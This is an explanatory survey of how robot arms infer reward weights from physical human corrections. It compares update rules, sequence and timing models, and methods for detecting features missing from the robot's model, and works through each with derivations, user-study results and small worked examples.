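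Zhang and Dragan also had 26 people teach a real robot arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Participants said that paths bent with the velocity penalty matched their intentions better than paths with a single displaced point. The robot also learned better from the bent paths, clearly in one test environment and marginally in the other. The researchers had shown participants the ideal path beforehand, so the study measured how well people could convey a preference they were given rather than their own.

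### Updating every weight at once

To learn from the intended trajectory, the robot needs to know how probable it would be under different weights. Losey and colleagues use the noisily rational model with a penalty for effort:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) = exp(R(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(R(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

The integral runs over every path the person might have wanted, which is far too much to compute while the arm is moving. They approximate it by looking only at paths close to the robot's own plan. The probability then becomes

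P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) is the feature difference. The robot also starts with a guess θ⁰ and a bell-shaped prior around it with variance α. Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all the pushes so far, taking the logarithm and dropping the terms that don't contain θ gives the quantity to maximise:

θ·(ΔΦ¹ + ΔΦ² + … + ΔΦᵗ) − ‖θ − θ⁰‖² / 2α

At the maximum the derivative with respect to θ is zero, so

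θ = θ⁰ + α(ΔΦ¹ + ΔΦ² + … + ΔΦᵗ)

Each new push therefore adds one more term:

new θ = old θ + αΔΦ

This is the all-at-once update. If the intended trajectory keeps the cup closer to the table than the planned one did, the weight on closeness to the table goes up, and the weights on all other features that changed are updated in the same way. The variance α is also the learning rate, so a robot with firm initial beliefs changes its weights less after each push. The derivation assumes that the pushes are independent given the weights, but later work on sequences of corrections does not make this assumption. The formula sets no limit on how large a weight can grow, but in practice the updates end when the person is satisfied with the new path and stops pushing.

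The whole procedure runs in a loop:

1. Plan the best path under the current weights.
2. Follow it with the spring-like controller, so that the person can push the arm aside.
3. If the person pushes, bend the planned path to get the intended trajectory.
4. Subtract the features of the planned path from those of the intended one.
5. Update the weights.
6. Plan a new path with the new weights and continue.

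In step 6, the robot replans from the original starting point, not from wherever the person has pushed the arm. Otherwise the spring would never pull back, and the person couldn't feel where the robot planned to go or tell whether it needed another push.

These shortcuts reduced performance only slightly in a simulation small enough to also run a fuller calculation, in which the robot tracked the probability of each possible objective. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret (the reward lost compared with the ideal path) was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the fuller one.

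Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with ten people, who had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry the cup lower or keep it away from a laptop. Participants used less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm than with an arm that only used impedance control, and the learning arm followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning arm understood them at 5.10, against 1.70 for the other arm, but they did not find it more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

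These tasks could not show whether the robot had picked out the intended feature, because only one weight was unknown. The reward had two features, path length and one specific to the task, and a single weight set the trade-off between them. Bajcsy and colleagues noted that with more features the robot would have to work out what the person was trying to correct, and expected that it would probably have to gather information actively. The 2018 rule is meant to work without active information gathering.

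### Updating only one weight

The one-at-a-time rule assumes that the person means to change a single feature at any moment, though it may be a different feature a moment later. The robot has to infer which one from the feature difference.

Losey and colleagues start from what an ideal correction would look like. The robot's planned path is the best one for its current weights, so changing weight i slightly would change the best path and therefore its features. The direction of that change is

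J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ_i

A perfect corrector who wanted to change only weight i would produce a feature difference pointing along J_i. Real people will miss by some amount, so the model gives higher probability to feature differences that lie further along that direction:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|)

The robot computes |J_i·ΔΦ| for every feature and picks the feature with the largest value. It uses the absolute value because the person may want more or less of the feature.

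Finding J_i means working out how the best path would shift for a small change in every weight, which is again too slow for a moving arm. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing weight i mostly changes feature i. J_i becomes a list of zeros with a one in position i, and J_i·ΔΦ becomes simply ΔΦ_i. The robot then picks the feature that the push changed most and updates only its weight:

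new θ_i = old θ_i + αΔΦ_i

With two features that respond equally strongly to their own weights, this shortcut doesn't affect which one the robot picks. Suppose the push changes them by x and y, and changing either weight also moves the other feature by a fraction b. The full rule compares |x + by| with |bx + y|, and

(x + by)² − (bx + y)² = (1 − b²)(x² − y²)

As long as b is between −1 and 1, both versions select the feature that changed more. With three or more features, they can select different ones, because a feature that changed only moderately may be closely tied to several others that also changed.

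The shortcut makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales. Suppose a push lowers the cup by 0.12 metres and tilts it by 9 degrees. A robot comparing those raw numbers would pick tilt, but if the units were centimetres and radians, it would pick height. Losey and colleagues normalise all features to have the same sensitivity. Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 is not quite enough to do this. On a table two metres long, moving the cup 10 cm sideways uses 5% of the available range, while a 9-degree twist of the wrist uses 10% of a range from upright to horizontal. The robot would pick the twist, although most people would probably consider it the smaller change. Choosing the scales therefore means deciding in advance how large a change in one feature should count as equal to a given change in another.

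The all-at-once rule also depends on scale, but a badly scaled feature gets too large or too small an update under that rule, whereas under the one-at-a-time rule it can take the whole update away from another feature.

### A push and a slip

A small example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. The robot has one feature for how close the cup is to the table and another for how far the cup tilts. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The person wants the cup carried lower and doesn't care about tilt, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0. The robot's initial estimate is therefore 0.5 away from the true weights.

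The person pushes the arm down, which raises the cup's closeness to the table by 0.40 on the scaled feature and tilts the cup by 0.15. In a second version of the push, the person's wrist slips and the cup tilts by 0.45.

| Push | Rule | New weight, closeness | New weight, tilt | Distance from true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt changes by 0.15 | All-at-once | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| Tilt changes by 0.15 | One-at-a-time | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
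| Tilt changes by 0.45 | All-at-once | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.38 |
| Tilt changes by 0.45 | One-at-a-time | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

After the first push, both robots have learned the same thing about height. The one-at-a-time robot ignores the cup's tilt, but the all-at-once robot has also learned a small reward for tilting the cup, so its next plan may include a tilt. If the person's hand tilts the cup a little on every downward push, that reward will keep growing until they notice and push the other way.

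After the slip, the one-at-a-time robot has learned only the mistake. Its estimate of what the person wants is less accurate than before the push, and the person has to undo the tilt and still teach it about the height. The all-at-once robot also learns a reward for tilt, but it makes some progress on the height.

In both cases, the rule commits to one feature on weak evidence. If the two features are equally likely beforehand, closeness has a probability of only 56% after the first push, since exp(0.40) is about 1.28 times exp(0.15). After the slip, tilt has a probability of 51%. The robot then applies the whole update to the more probable feature and discards the rest of the information. The formula also has no parameter for how careful the person is, so a careful person and a careless one who produced the same feature difference would get the same update.

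### Simulated and real corrections

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules on their simulated coffee drinker, who tends to pull the arm inwards while pressing it down. The robot was a point moving in a plane, and it used three features: path length, distance to the table and distance to the person. The researchers fixed the weight on path length. The true weights were 0.5 for distance to the table and 0 for distance to the person, and the robot started with both at 0. The simulated person corrected the robot whenever it strayed too far from the desired path.

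The two rules behaved identically when the corrections were exact. When the corrections were noisy and biased, the person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. The one-at-a-time rule can filter out a consistent bias like this one as long as the unintended change is smaller than the intended one.

The results were less clear in the study with real people. Twelve participants taught the seven-jointed arm to carry a cup, using both rules on two tasks. The features were path length, distance from the table and cup orientation. In the first task, only the weight on table distance was wrong, as in the simulation. In the second, the weight on cup orientation was also wrong.

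| | Only table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in cup orientation | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in table distance | One-at-a-time worse | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
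| Interaction time and force | No significant effect | No significant effect |

With real people, the one-at-a-time rule had a clear advantage when two weights were wrong. From the simulation, one might have expected the rule to help most when one weight was wrong, because that was the case simulated. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching task gets harder, but say it isn't yet clear which rule is better for simple tasks.

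The result on table distance was probably poor because each push can update only one weight. If a downward push tilts the cup more than it lowers it, the robot updates the cup weight and learns nothing about the table. Over a whole task, the cup weight drifts less than it would under the all-at-once rule, but the table weight also moves less toward its correct value. This explanation would fit both results in the first task, though the study did not test it directly.

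When the robot updated one feature at a time, people made fewer corrections that taught it the opposite of what they wanted, but they pushed for about as long and about as hard, which limits the practical case for the rule. The rule also had no significant overall effect on the regret of the path the arm followed. Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they had meant to change and said they had less to undo, but they did not feel more successful at teaching it.

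The researchers had told participants how each rule worked and which one the robot was using, to reduce learning effects during the task. This also let participants adapt by correcting height and orientation separately, which someone using a robot at home might not think to do.

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, later used the one-at-a-time rule as a baseline for a method of their own. They ask when an update brings the weights closer to the truth. If e is the current error (the true weights minus the estimated ones) and g is the change that the rule proposes before scaling by α, the update helps when

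‖e − αg‖² < ‖e‖²

The slip in the worked example fails this test under the one-at-a-time rule but passes it under the all-at-once rule. StROL adds a correction term from a small neural network to an existing update rule. Before the robot is used with people, the network trains on simulated people whose pushes contain random errors and learns to make the inequality hold for as many pushes as possible.

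Twelve people then used StROL, the one-at-a-time rule and another older method to teach an arm three tasks with three or four features each. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the arm, and regret was lower. With the two older methods, some participants corrected the arm for a long time and still got a poor result, while others gave up after a few pushes. Mehta and colleagues point out that learning one weight at a time slows learning overall. They did not include the plain all-at-once rule in the user study, so we can't tell from it whether that rule or the one-at-a-time rule would have done better with four features.

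Unlike the older rules, StROL also had a prior from its designers that listed a few likely combinations of preferences, including the correct answers to two of the three tasks. In simulations of a robot arm where that prior was wrong, StROL did about as well as the older methods. Some of its advantage therefore seems to come from knowing beforehand which features people tend to care about together.

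All of these rules assume that a push means something was wrong with the robot's plan. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people who supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. The arm's plan would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of trials. People withheld necessary corrections from the worse robot and made more unnecessary ones to the better robot, the reverse of what the researchers expected. An unnecessary push still changes some feature more than the others, so a learner that updates one feature at a time would alter a weight that may have been correct.

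A harder push bends the path further, so it produces a larger feature difference and a larger update. The same study gives some support for letting harder pushes count for more, since Wang and colleagues found that corrections involving more physical effort also tended to be more precise. The robot in their study followed a script and only appeared to learn, so they did not measure whether larger updates from harder pushes would improve the weights.

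### What a test with two or three features can show

In the 12-person study, Losey and colleagues deliberately chose easy-to-understand features. They showed participants the desired path and told them which aspects of the task the robot knew about. With this setup, the researchers knew the true weights and could tell exactly when an update went in the wrong direction. But it also removed several difficulties that a robot would face outside the laboratory, because the robot always had the feature the person wanted to change and the person always knew what it was.

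Having few features also helps the rule choose correctly. Suppose the intended feature changes by 0.40, and every other feature changes by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.20. With one other feature, as in the study, the unintended change would be larger than the intended one, and the rule would choose wrongly, in about 5% of pushes. That rises to 37% with ten other features and 61% with twenty. These figures assume that the slips are independent, which they probably aren't on a real arm, but each additional feature is another possible source of error. The all-at-once rule would also do worse with more features, because it would update slightly on every slip. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that real objectives will involve more features, some not intuitive to people, and that neither rule has been tested under those conditions.

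More importantly, height and tilt can change separately. A careful person can lower a cup without tilting it, so the unintended changes in these experiments were errors in how people pushed. We can learn little from them about features that change together because of how the scene is arranged.

### Features that always move together

In the scene with the laptop at the table edge, a drag that takes the cup 0.3 further from one also takes it 0.3 further from the other. With a learning rate of 0.5, the all-at-once rule adds 0.15 to both weights. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the features tie, and the robot will choose between them by something irrelevant, such as which comes first in its list. If the scales differ slightly, so that the laptop distance changes by 0.31 and the edge distance by 0.30, the rule will pick the laptop after this drag and every similar one. The laptop weight will keep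 growing while the edge weight stays at zero, and the result will look like a consistent finding. If the designer had used a slightly larger scale for the edge distance, the robot would have learned just as consistently that the person cared about the edge.

The problem also remains when a drag changes the two features by different amounts. If each drag raises the laptop distance by 0.3 and the edge distance by 0.2, a single drag favours the laptop by odds of only about 1.1 to 1 under the noisily rational model with β = 5. The one-at-a-time rule would choose the laptop immediately, and if the person cared about the edge, it would repeat the mistake after every drag. The assumption that people change one feature at a time limits how many weights the robot may update, but gives no evidence about which one is right.

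The mistake becomes apparent when someone moves the laptop to the far side of the table and a robot that picked the edge carries the coffee almost over the laptop. The person would then have to push the arm again, and because the laptop and the edge are now in different places, that push could show which one the correction was about.

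## Using the order and timing of corrections

Someone who pushes a robot arm several times during a task usually remembers the earlier pushes and plans for later ones. Update rules for single pushes ignore this. They treat each correction as an independent event, so the learner simply multiplies the probabilities:

P(push 1, push 2, … | θ) = P(push 1 | θ) × P(push 2 | θ) × …

Mehta and Losey describe a similar assumption in earlier methods that combine demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. The assumption keeps the calculation simple, but it doesn't account for how a later push may complete, compensate for or undo an earlier one.

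*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk et al., 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. The person wants the bag moved to the other side without squeezing or stretching it, but can move only one arm at a time. The first push brings one arm closer to the goal but squeezes the bag. The second moves the other arm to match, which restores the bag's shape.

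Interpreting each correction independently loses information, as this example with invented numbers shows. Progress towards the goal and the shape of the bag are each scored from 0 to 1. One hypothetical person gives both features a weight of 1, while another gives progress a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0.

| Push | Progress | Shape | Gain if shape matters | Gain if only progress matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
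| First | 0 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both people gain 0.8 in total, because the second push restores the shape the first one lost. If the robot did not replan between pushes, the all-at-once rule would end with a weight of zero on shape. The two-option model with β = 5 does worse, favouring the person who doesn't care about shape by 1.25 to 1.

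### Scoring a whole sequence

In the method of Li and colleagues, each push bends the path that the previous push left behind, which produces a series of paths ξ¹, ξ², …, ξᴷ. For a given set of weights θ, the learner scores the series with an auxiliary reward:

D(θ) = Σ ρᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξᵗ) − γ Σ ‖aᵗ‖²

Here aᵗ is the force of push t, and ρ reduces the importance of earlier paths. The first sum includes every intermediate path as well as the final one, because Li and colleagues assume that people won't crush the bag now just to save a push later. The second sum, scaled by γ, penalizes effort, which counts against any weights under which some of the pushes would have been pointless.

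The learner then compares this score with D*(θ), the best score the person could have achieved under the same weights with the same number of pushes:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

In the grocery example, with ρ = 1 and effort ignored, suppose that pushing the same arm twice would have raised progress to 1.0 but reduced shape to 0.2. For a person who cares about shape, the actual pushes score 1.1 + 1.8 = 2.9, which is the best available. For a person who cares only about progress, the actual pushes score 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, while pushing the same arm twice would have scored 1.5. If the learner multiplies this shortfall of 0.2 by the same β of 5, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that shape matters. The temporary squeeze no longer counts as evidence against shape, since even a careful person couldn't have avoided it.

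Finding D*(θ) is slow because it means choosing both when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues do this part before the task:

1. For each candidate set of weights, draw some push times at random.
2. Find the best forces for those times by gradient-based optimisation.
3. Repeat with other times and store the best score.
4. During the task, compute D(θ) after each push and compare it with the stored score.
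5. Update the probability of each candidate and replan the path.

They compared the sequence method with the independent method and with a final-path method, which waits until the end and compares only the final path with the original one. In an online study, 15 people used arrow keys to correct simulated robots. The final-path method was about as accurate as the sequence method with one robot, but its accuracy dropped sharply with two robots, which people could only correct one at a time. The sequence method outperformed the independent one in both settings.

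Nine people then taught two real arms to carry the grocery bag, in five episodes each. The robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of episodes with the sequence method, 53% with the final-path method and 31% with the independent method, compared with the one-third expected from guessing. With the independent method, the probability of the correct weights sometimes started high and then fell as people made more corrections.

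The task suited the sequence method because no single push could move the bag towards the goal without changing its shape. The researchers also told participants which preferences to teach. The results show that assuming corrections are independent can fail badly when people have to fix one problem at a time, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

The order of corrections doesn't help with a laptop fixed at the table edge, because the constant difference between the two distances cancels here too.

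### What the moment of a push implies

Timing can help show which of two features a correction was about if the robot encounters them at different moments. Suppose the arm carries a cup along the table edge for four seconds before it comes near a laptop. Someone worried about the edge would probably intervene early. Waiting until the arm reaches the laptop is evidence that the laptop matters to the person, even if the push moves the cup away from both.

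Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether timing helps a robot infer a goal position. They used 3,585 corrections by 120 people who had supervised an arm placing coloured shapes into holes. Their main model combines the moment t of the intervention with spatial evidence s, which is where the person grasped the gripper and how they first moved it:

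P(g | t, s, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)⁰·⁸ × P(s | g)⁰·²

For the timing part, a neural network takes seven measures of the robot's motion relative to a candidate goal g, such as how directly the arm is heading there. It estimates the probability that a person with that goal would have intervened by each moment. The increase in this probability from one moment to the next gives P(t | g, ξ). For the spatial part, a second network predicts where the person will release the gripper, and a statistical model of how far from the goal people usually release it turns this prediction into P(s | g). The researchers chose the exponents by trying different values.

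For corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, the combined model inferred the goal more accurately than timing or spatial evidence alone. With the latest corrections included, it was less accurate than spatial evidence alone, because people who intervene late often grasp the gripper close to the goal. Timing also didn't help once the robot knew where the person had released the gripper, so it is mainly useful for guessing the goal before the correction ends.

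The model assumes that the time and place of a correction are independent once the goal and the robot's path are known. In the data, however, timing correlated with the height at which people grasped the gripper (−0.60). Wang and colleagues consider this correlation unimportant because the goals differ in horizontal position, but the assumption could cause problems in a task where height matters.

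In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), two of these researchers turned 876 of the corrections into comparisons. For the period after the person intervened, they ranked each point on the corrected path above the corresponding point on the robot's planned path. For the period before the person intervened, they assumed that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse, so they ranked each moment above the next. They trained a separate value function on each set of comparisons, also using the true goals to guide the training, and tested how well each function could infer the goal and predict when the person would intervene.

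The comparisons from after the intervention worked particularly well for inferring the goal, and those from before it worked best for predicting the intervention. Shuffling the order of the values made the combined model's predictions worse, so the order carried information. The combined model did about as well on people whose corrections it had not trained on. But it was not significantly better at inferring the goal than the model that used only the corrected motion. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot. Both timing studies look at goal positions rather than the choice between features such as a laptop and a table edge.

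### Making the update rule more forgiving

A learner could also keep treating pushes one by one but use a rule that limits the damage from bad ones. This is the idea behind StROL, the method of Mehta and colleagues. They picture the robot's estimate as a moving point that should settle at the person's true weights. Their condition for a helpful push can be rearranged to

α‖g‖² < 2 e·g

where, as before, e is the error, g the proposed change and α the learning rate. The change must point at least partly towards the true weights, and it can't be too large. If a single weight is 0.5 too low, any increase smaller than 1.0 helps, while a larger one overshoots so far that the estimate ends up worse. A person who pushes too hard can therefore send the robot back and forth between avoiding an object and approaching it.

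StROL's network learns its correction term ĝ in four steps:

1. Draw a simulated person's true weights from the designer's prior, along with a robot position and a starting estimate.
2. Find the push that would bring the estimate closest to the true weights under the original rule.
3. Add a random error to the push.
4. Adjust the network to make α²‖g + ĝ‖² − 2α e·(g + ĝ) as negative as possible across many such pushes.

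With a real person, the true weights are no longer available, so the network uses only the push, the situation and the current estimate. Mehta and colleagues also kept ĝ no larger than g so that it couldn't outweigh the original rule.

For a simulated arm, StROL's network was trained on random errors of 25% of the largest push, with no bias. In tests with 50% error and 50% bias, its regret was still lower than that of the older rules. In a simulated driving task with the same error and bias, StROL did no better than most of the alternatives.

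Participants in the user study spent less time on corrections with StROL and found the robot more intuitive to teach. The statistical tests on correction time and regret pooled all three tasks, so it is unclear how much StROL helped with the task whose correct weights were missing from the prior.

The prior matters even more when the evidence is ambiguous. If the prior is that most people worry about laptops, StROL will tend to treat an unclear drag as a preference about the laptop. This would suit most people but make the robot harder to teach for someone who cares about the table edge. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a correction could stop people from teaching unusual preferences at all.

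### Why people push when they do

All these methods need some assumption about why people intervene. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision to intervene as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do. The person intervenes if the expected benefit outweighs the effort, so they are more likely to intervene when a mistake would do more harm, such as when the robot is handling a glass jar.

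Real interventions are harder to predict. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. People tended to intervene after progress had stalled, while the quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions. However, only about 18% of the interventions predicted by the stalled-progress rule happened. The corrections were also unreliable, since 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from success.

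People's expectations of the robot also affect when they correct it. In the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, when both robots moved in the ordinary, efficient way, people corrected the more competent one with 14% of its path left and the less competent one with only 5% left. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. An early push may therefore reflect the robot's record as well as the seriousness of its current mistake.

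Reactions can also be late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observed this in people supervising a simulated car. Supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. If someone worried about the table edge reacts four seconds late, the arm may already be beside the laptop, and a learner that relies on timing would wrongly attribute the correction to the laptop.

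Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to rate afterwards how late each intervention had been, on a four-point scale. Their method assumes that driving that provoked an intervention was worse than driving that an equally or less tolerant supervisor allowed. With this method, 34% of runs on a simulated highway ended in a crash or a similar failure, compared with 85% when the car only imitated the interventions. At a simulated intersection, the rates were 40% and 45%.

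In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens showed 34 people videos of robots learning and asked how they would help. Some said they would deliberately leave the robot alone, which the researchers interpret as a way to encourage independence or test what it had learned. The lack of a push is therefore weak evidence that a person approves of what the robot is doing, although these participants could only describe what they would do, not intervene.

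The evidence on politeness is indirect. *Effects of collaborative robot's politeness and errors on users' perceptions* (2022) cites earlier research by Nass, who found that people tend to behave politely towards computers once a conversation has begun. It is unclear whether this politeness would make anyone slower to push a robot arm.

Hilpert and colleagues note that cumbersome teaching can tire people. But in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what we would expect if they were getting tired. They may have become better at judging the robot over their 64 trials. Fatigue could still matter for someone who supervises a robot all day.

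## When no known feature explains the correction

The size, order and timing of a push can help a robot identify the feature the person meant only if that feature is on the robot's list. Suppose a robot's only task feature is the distance from a cup to the table. Someone twists the gripper to bring the cup upright, and lowers the cup by 2 cm in the process. The robot has no feature for tilt, so the feature difference contains only the small change in height. Both update rules for single pushes will therefore change the weight on height, and the robot will carry the cup lower but just as tilted as before.

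Tracking probabilities doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule only ranks the listed objectives against each other. If the correction has a probability of one in a thousand under the best objective and one in ten thousand under the others, the best one still ends up ten times as probable as any other that started with the same probability.

Bobu and colleagues call this problem hypothesis space misspecification. They describe a robot arm that had a feature for height but none for tilt. As a person kept trying to turn the cup upright, the arm learned weights on height that were unrelated to the correction, and its path began to oscillate.

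### Estimating reliability along with the weights

Their remedy uses β, the parameter for how reliably people choose good options. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot infer it together with the weights:

P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) P(θ, β)

They call the inferred β situational confidence. It measures how well an objective the robot can represent explains a given human input.

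This only works if all the weight vectors have the same length. The noisily rational formula contains β and the weights only as a product, so weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5 predict exactly the same choices as weights of (3, 4) with β = 1. If the length were free, larger weights could always offset a low β. Bobu and colleagues therefore give every weight vector a length of 1.

For a given set of weights, the best-fitting β follows from the logarithm of the formula:

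log P(ξ | θ, β) = βR(ξ) − log Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is R(ξ) minus the average reward that a person with that β would get. The best fit is therefore the β at which people would, on average, get the same reward as this person did. If the chosen path is no better than the average path, the best-fitting β is zero, which describes someone choosing at random.

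In this invented example, the first weight rewards carrying the cup low and the second rewards keeping it away from a laptop. The table gives the reward of four paths under three sets of weights.

| Path | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

If the person picks path A, weights of (1, 0) explain the choice well, and the fit improves as β grows. If the person picks D, perhaps because it stays furthest from their body, the robot has no good explanation, since D is worse than average in every column. At β = 5, all three sets of weights give D a probability of 3% or 4%, compared with 25% under random choice. The robot therefore shifts most of its probability to the lowest values of β, whatever the weights. At those values, all weights predict nearly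 the same behaviour, so the robot's belief about the weights hardly changes.

The example also shows how easily a missing feature can go unnoticed. If the robot allowed negative weights, (−0.71, −0.71) would make D the best of the four paths, and the robot would conclude with high confidence that the person likes cups held high and near laptops. When Bobu and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations, they allowed only non-negative weights. They compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

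What a robot should do when its confidence is low depends on the setting. The suggested options are to stop and ask, ignore the input, or keep planning with its earlier beliefs.

### Whether an easier push would have done the same

The joint calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then looks for a push that will do it. Let u be the actual push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Both pushes give the same reward under any weights, so the reward cancels and only the effort remains:

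P(u | β) ∝ β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Taking the logarithm and setting the derivative to zero gives

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Confidence is therefore high if the person wasted little effort and low if they wasted a lot.

Suppose a robot's only feature is height, with k = 2 and λ = 1. A push of 4 units down and 1 unit sideways has a squared size of 17. Pushing 4 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as far, with a squared size of 16, so the difference is 1 and β is 1. A push of 1 unit down and 4 units sideways also has a squared size of 17, but pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as far, with a squared size of 1. The difference is now 16 and β is about 0.06. The person presumably pushed sideways for a reason, but the robot has no feature that could represent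 it.

To decide what counts as low, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes for which they knew whether the relevant feature was on the robot's list. They fitted one distribution of β to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones, separately for each feature because people often change several by accident. During a task, the robot then does the following:

1. Bend the planned path to get the intended trajectory, and compute the feature difference ΔΦ.
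2. Find the smallest push that would have produced the same ΔΦ.
3. Compute β from the difference in effort.
4. Use the fitted distributions to estimate p, the probability that a known feature explains the push.
5. Update the weights by new θ = old θ + αpΔΦ, and plan a new path.

With p = 1 this is the ordinary all-at-once update, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. The probability p also depends on the new weights, so the robot solves step 5 numerically.

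### Tests on a robot arm

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered the best-fitting β for all 12 together to about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration, but the robot still identified the correct weights. The robot had no feature for distance to the person, and when people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, confidence was low under all 19 sets of weights.

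The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also stayed well clear of the laptop. From these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people took the shortest way past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence in the wrong explanation, but only because some routes separated the two features.

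The same failure would occur with a laptop fixed at the table edge. If the robot had a feature for the edge but not for the laptop, a person dragging the cup away from the laptop would also efficiently move it away from the edge. The push test would detect no wasted effort, so the robot would update the wrong weight at full strength.

Confidence can also be low when the robot already has the right feature. The robot's feature for carrying the cup low added up the cup's distance to the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to the table immediately and then moved it sideways. Most people lowered it gradually. From one such demonstration, the robot couldn't reliably tell what the person wanted, but it could from all 12.

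Another 12 people corrected the robot arm by pushing it to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. When it didn't, the push still noticeably changed the features that were in the model, and a robot using an ordinary update rule would have learned from those changes.

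Another 12 people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they had to correct. In those tasks, regret was lower and the weights wandered less when β was estimated than when it was fixed. In the other tasks, neither measure differed significantly. Participants agreed that estimating β reduced unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot completed the task or understood them any better. This is to be expected, since the method keeps a robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't give it the missing feature.

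A missing feature can sometimes look like slight noise, and no better threshold would prevent this. The researchers think only more, and more varied, input can reveal the missing feature, because a wrong objective may fit one push but is unlikely to fit many different ones. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. Someone who finds it awkward to push straight down may push at an angle, and the wasted effort lowers β just as a missing feature would.

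Errors in the model of the person also affect the weights. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments, though, the reward error fell consistently as the model came closer to real behaviour, so the worst case may be unusual. Some wrong assumptions are also safer than others. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Milli and Dragan found that a learner does worse if it mistakes people who are just doing the task for deliberate teachers than if it makes the opposite mistake.

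### Teaching the missing feature

When a robot detects that it lacks a feature, it can ask the person to teach just that feature, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. It could instead ask for demonstrations of the whole task and train a neural network to find the feature in them, but a network flexible enough to represent any feature can fit a few demonstrations in many ways. If the robot knows the feature but is uncertain of its weight, it needs to ask a different kind of question.

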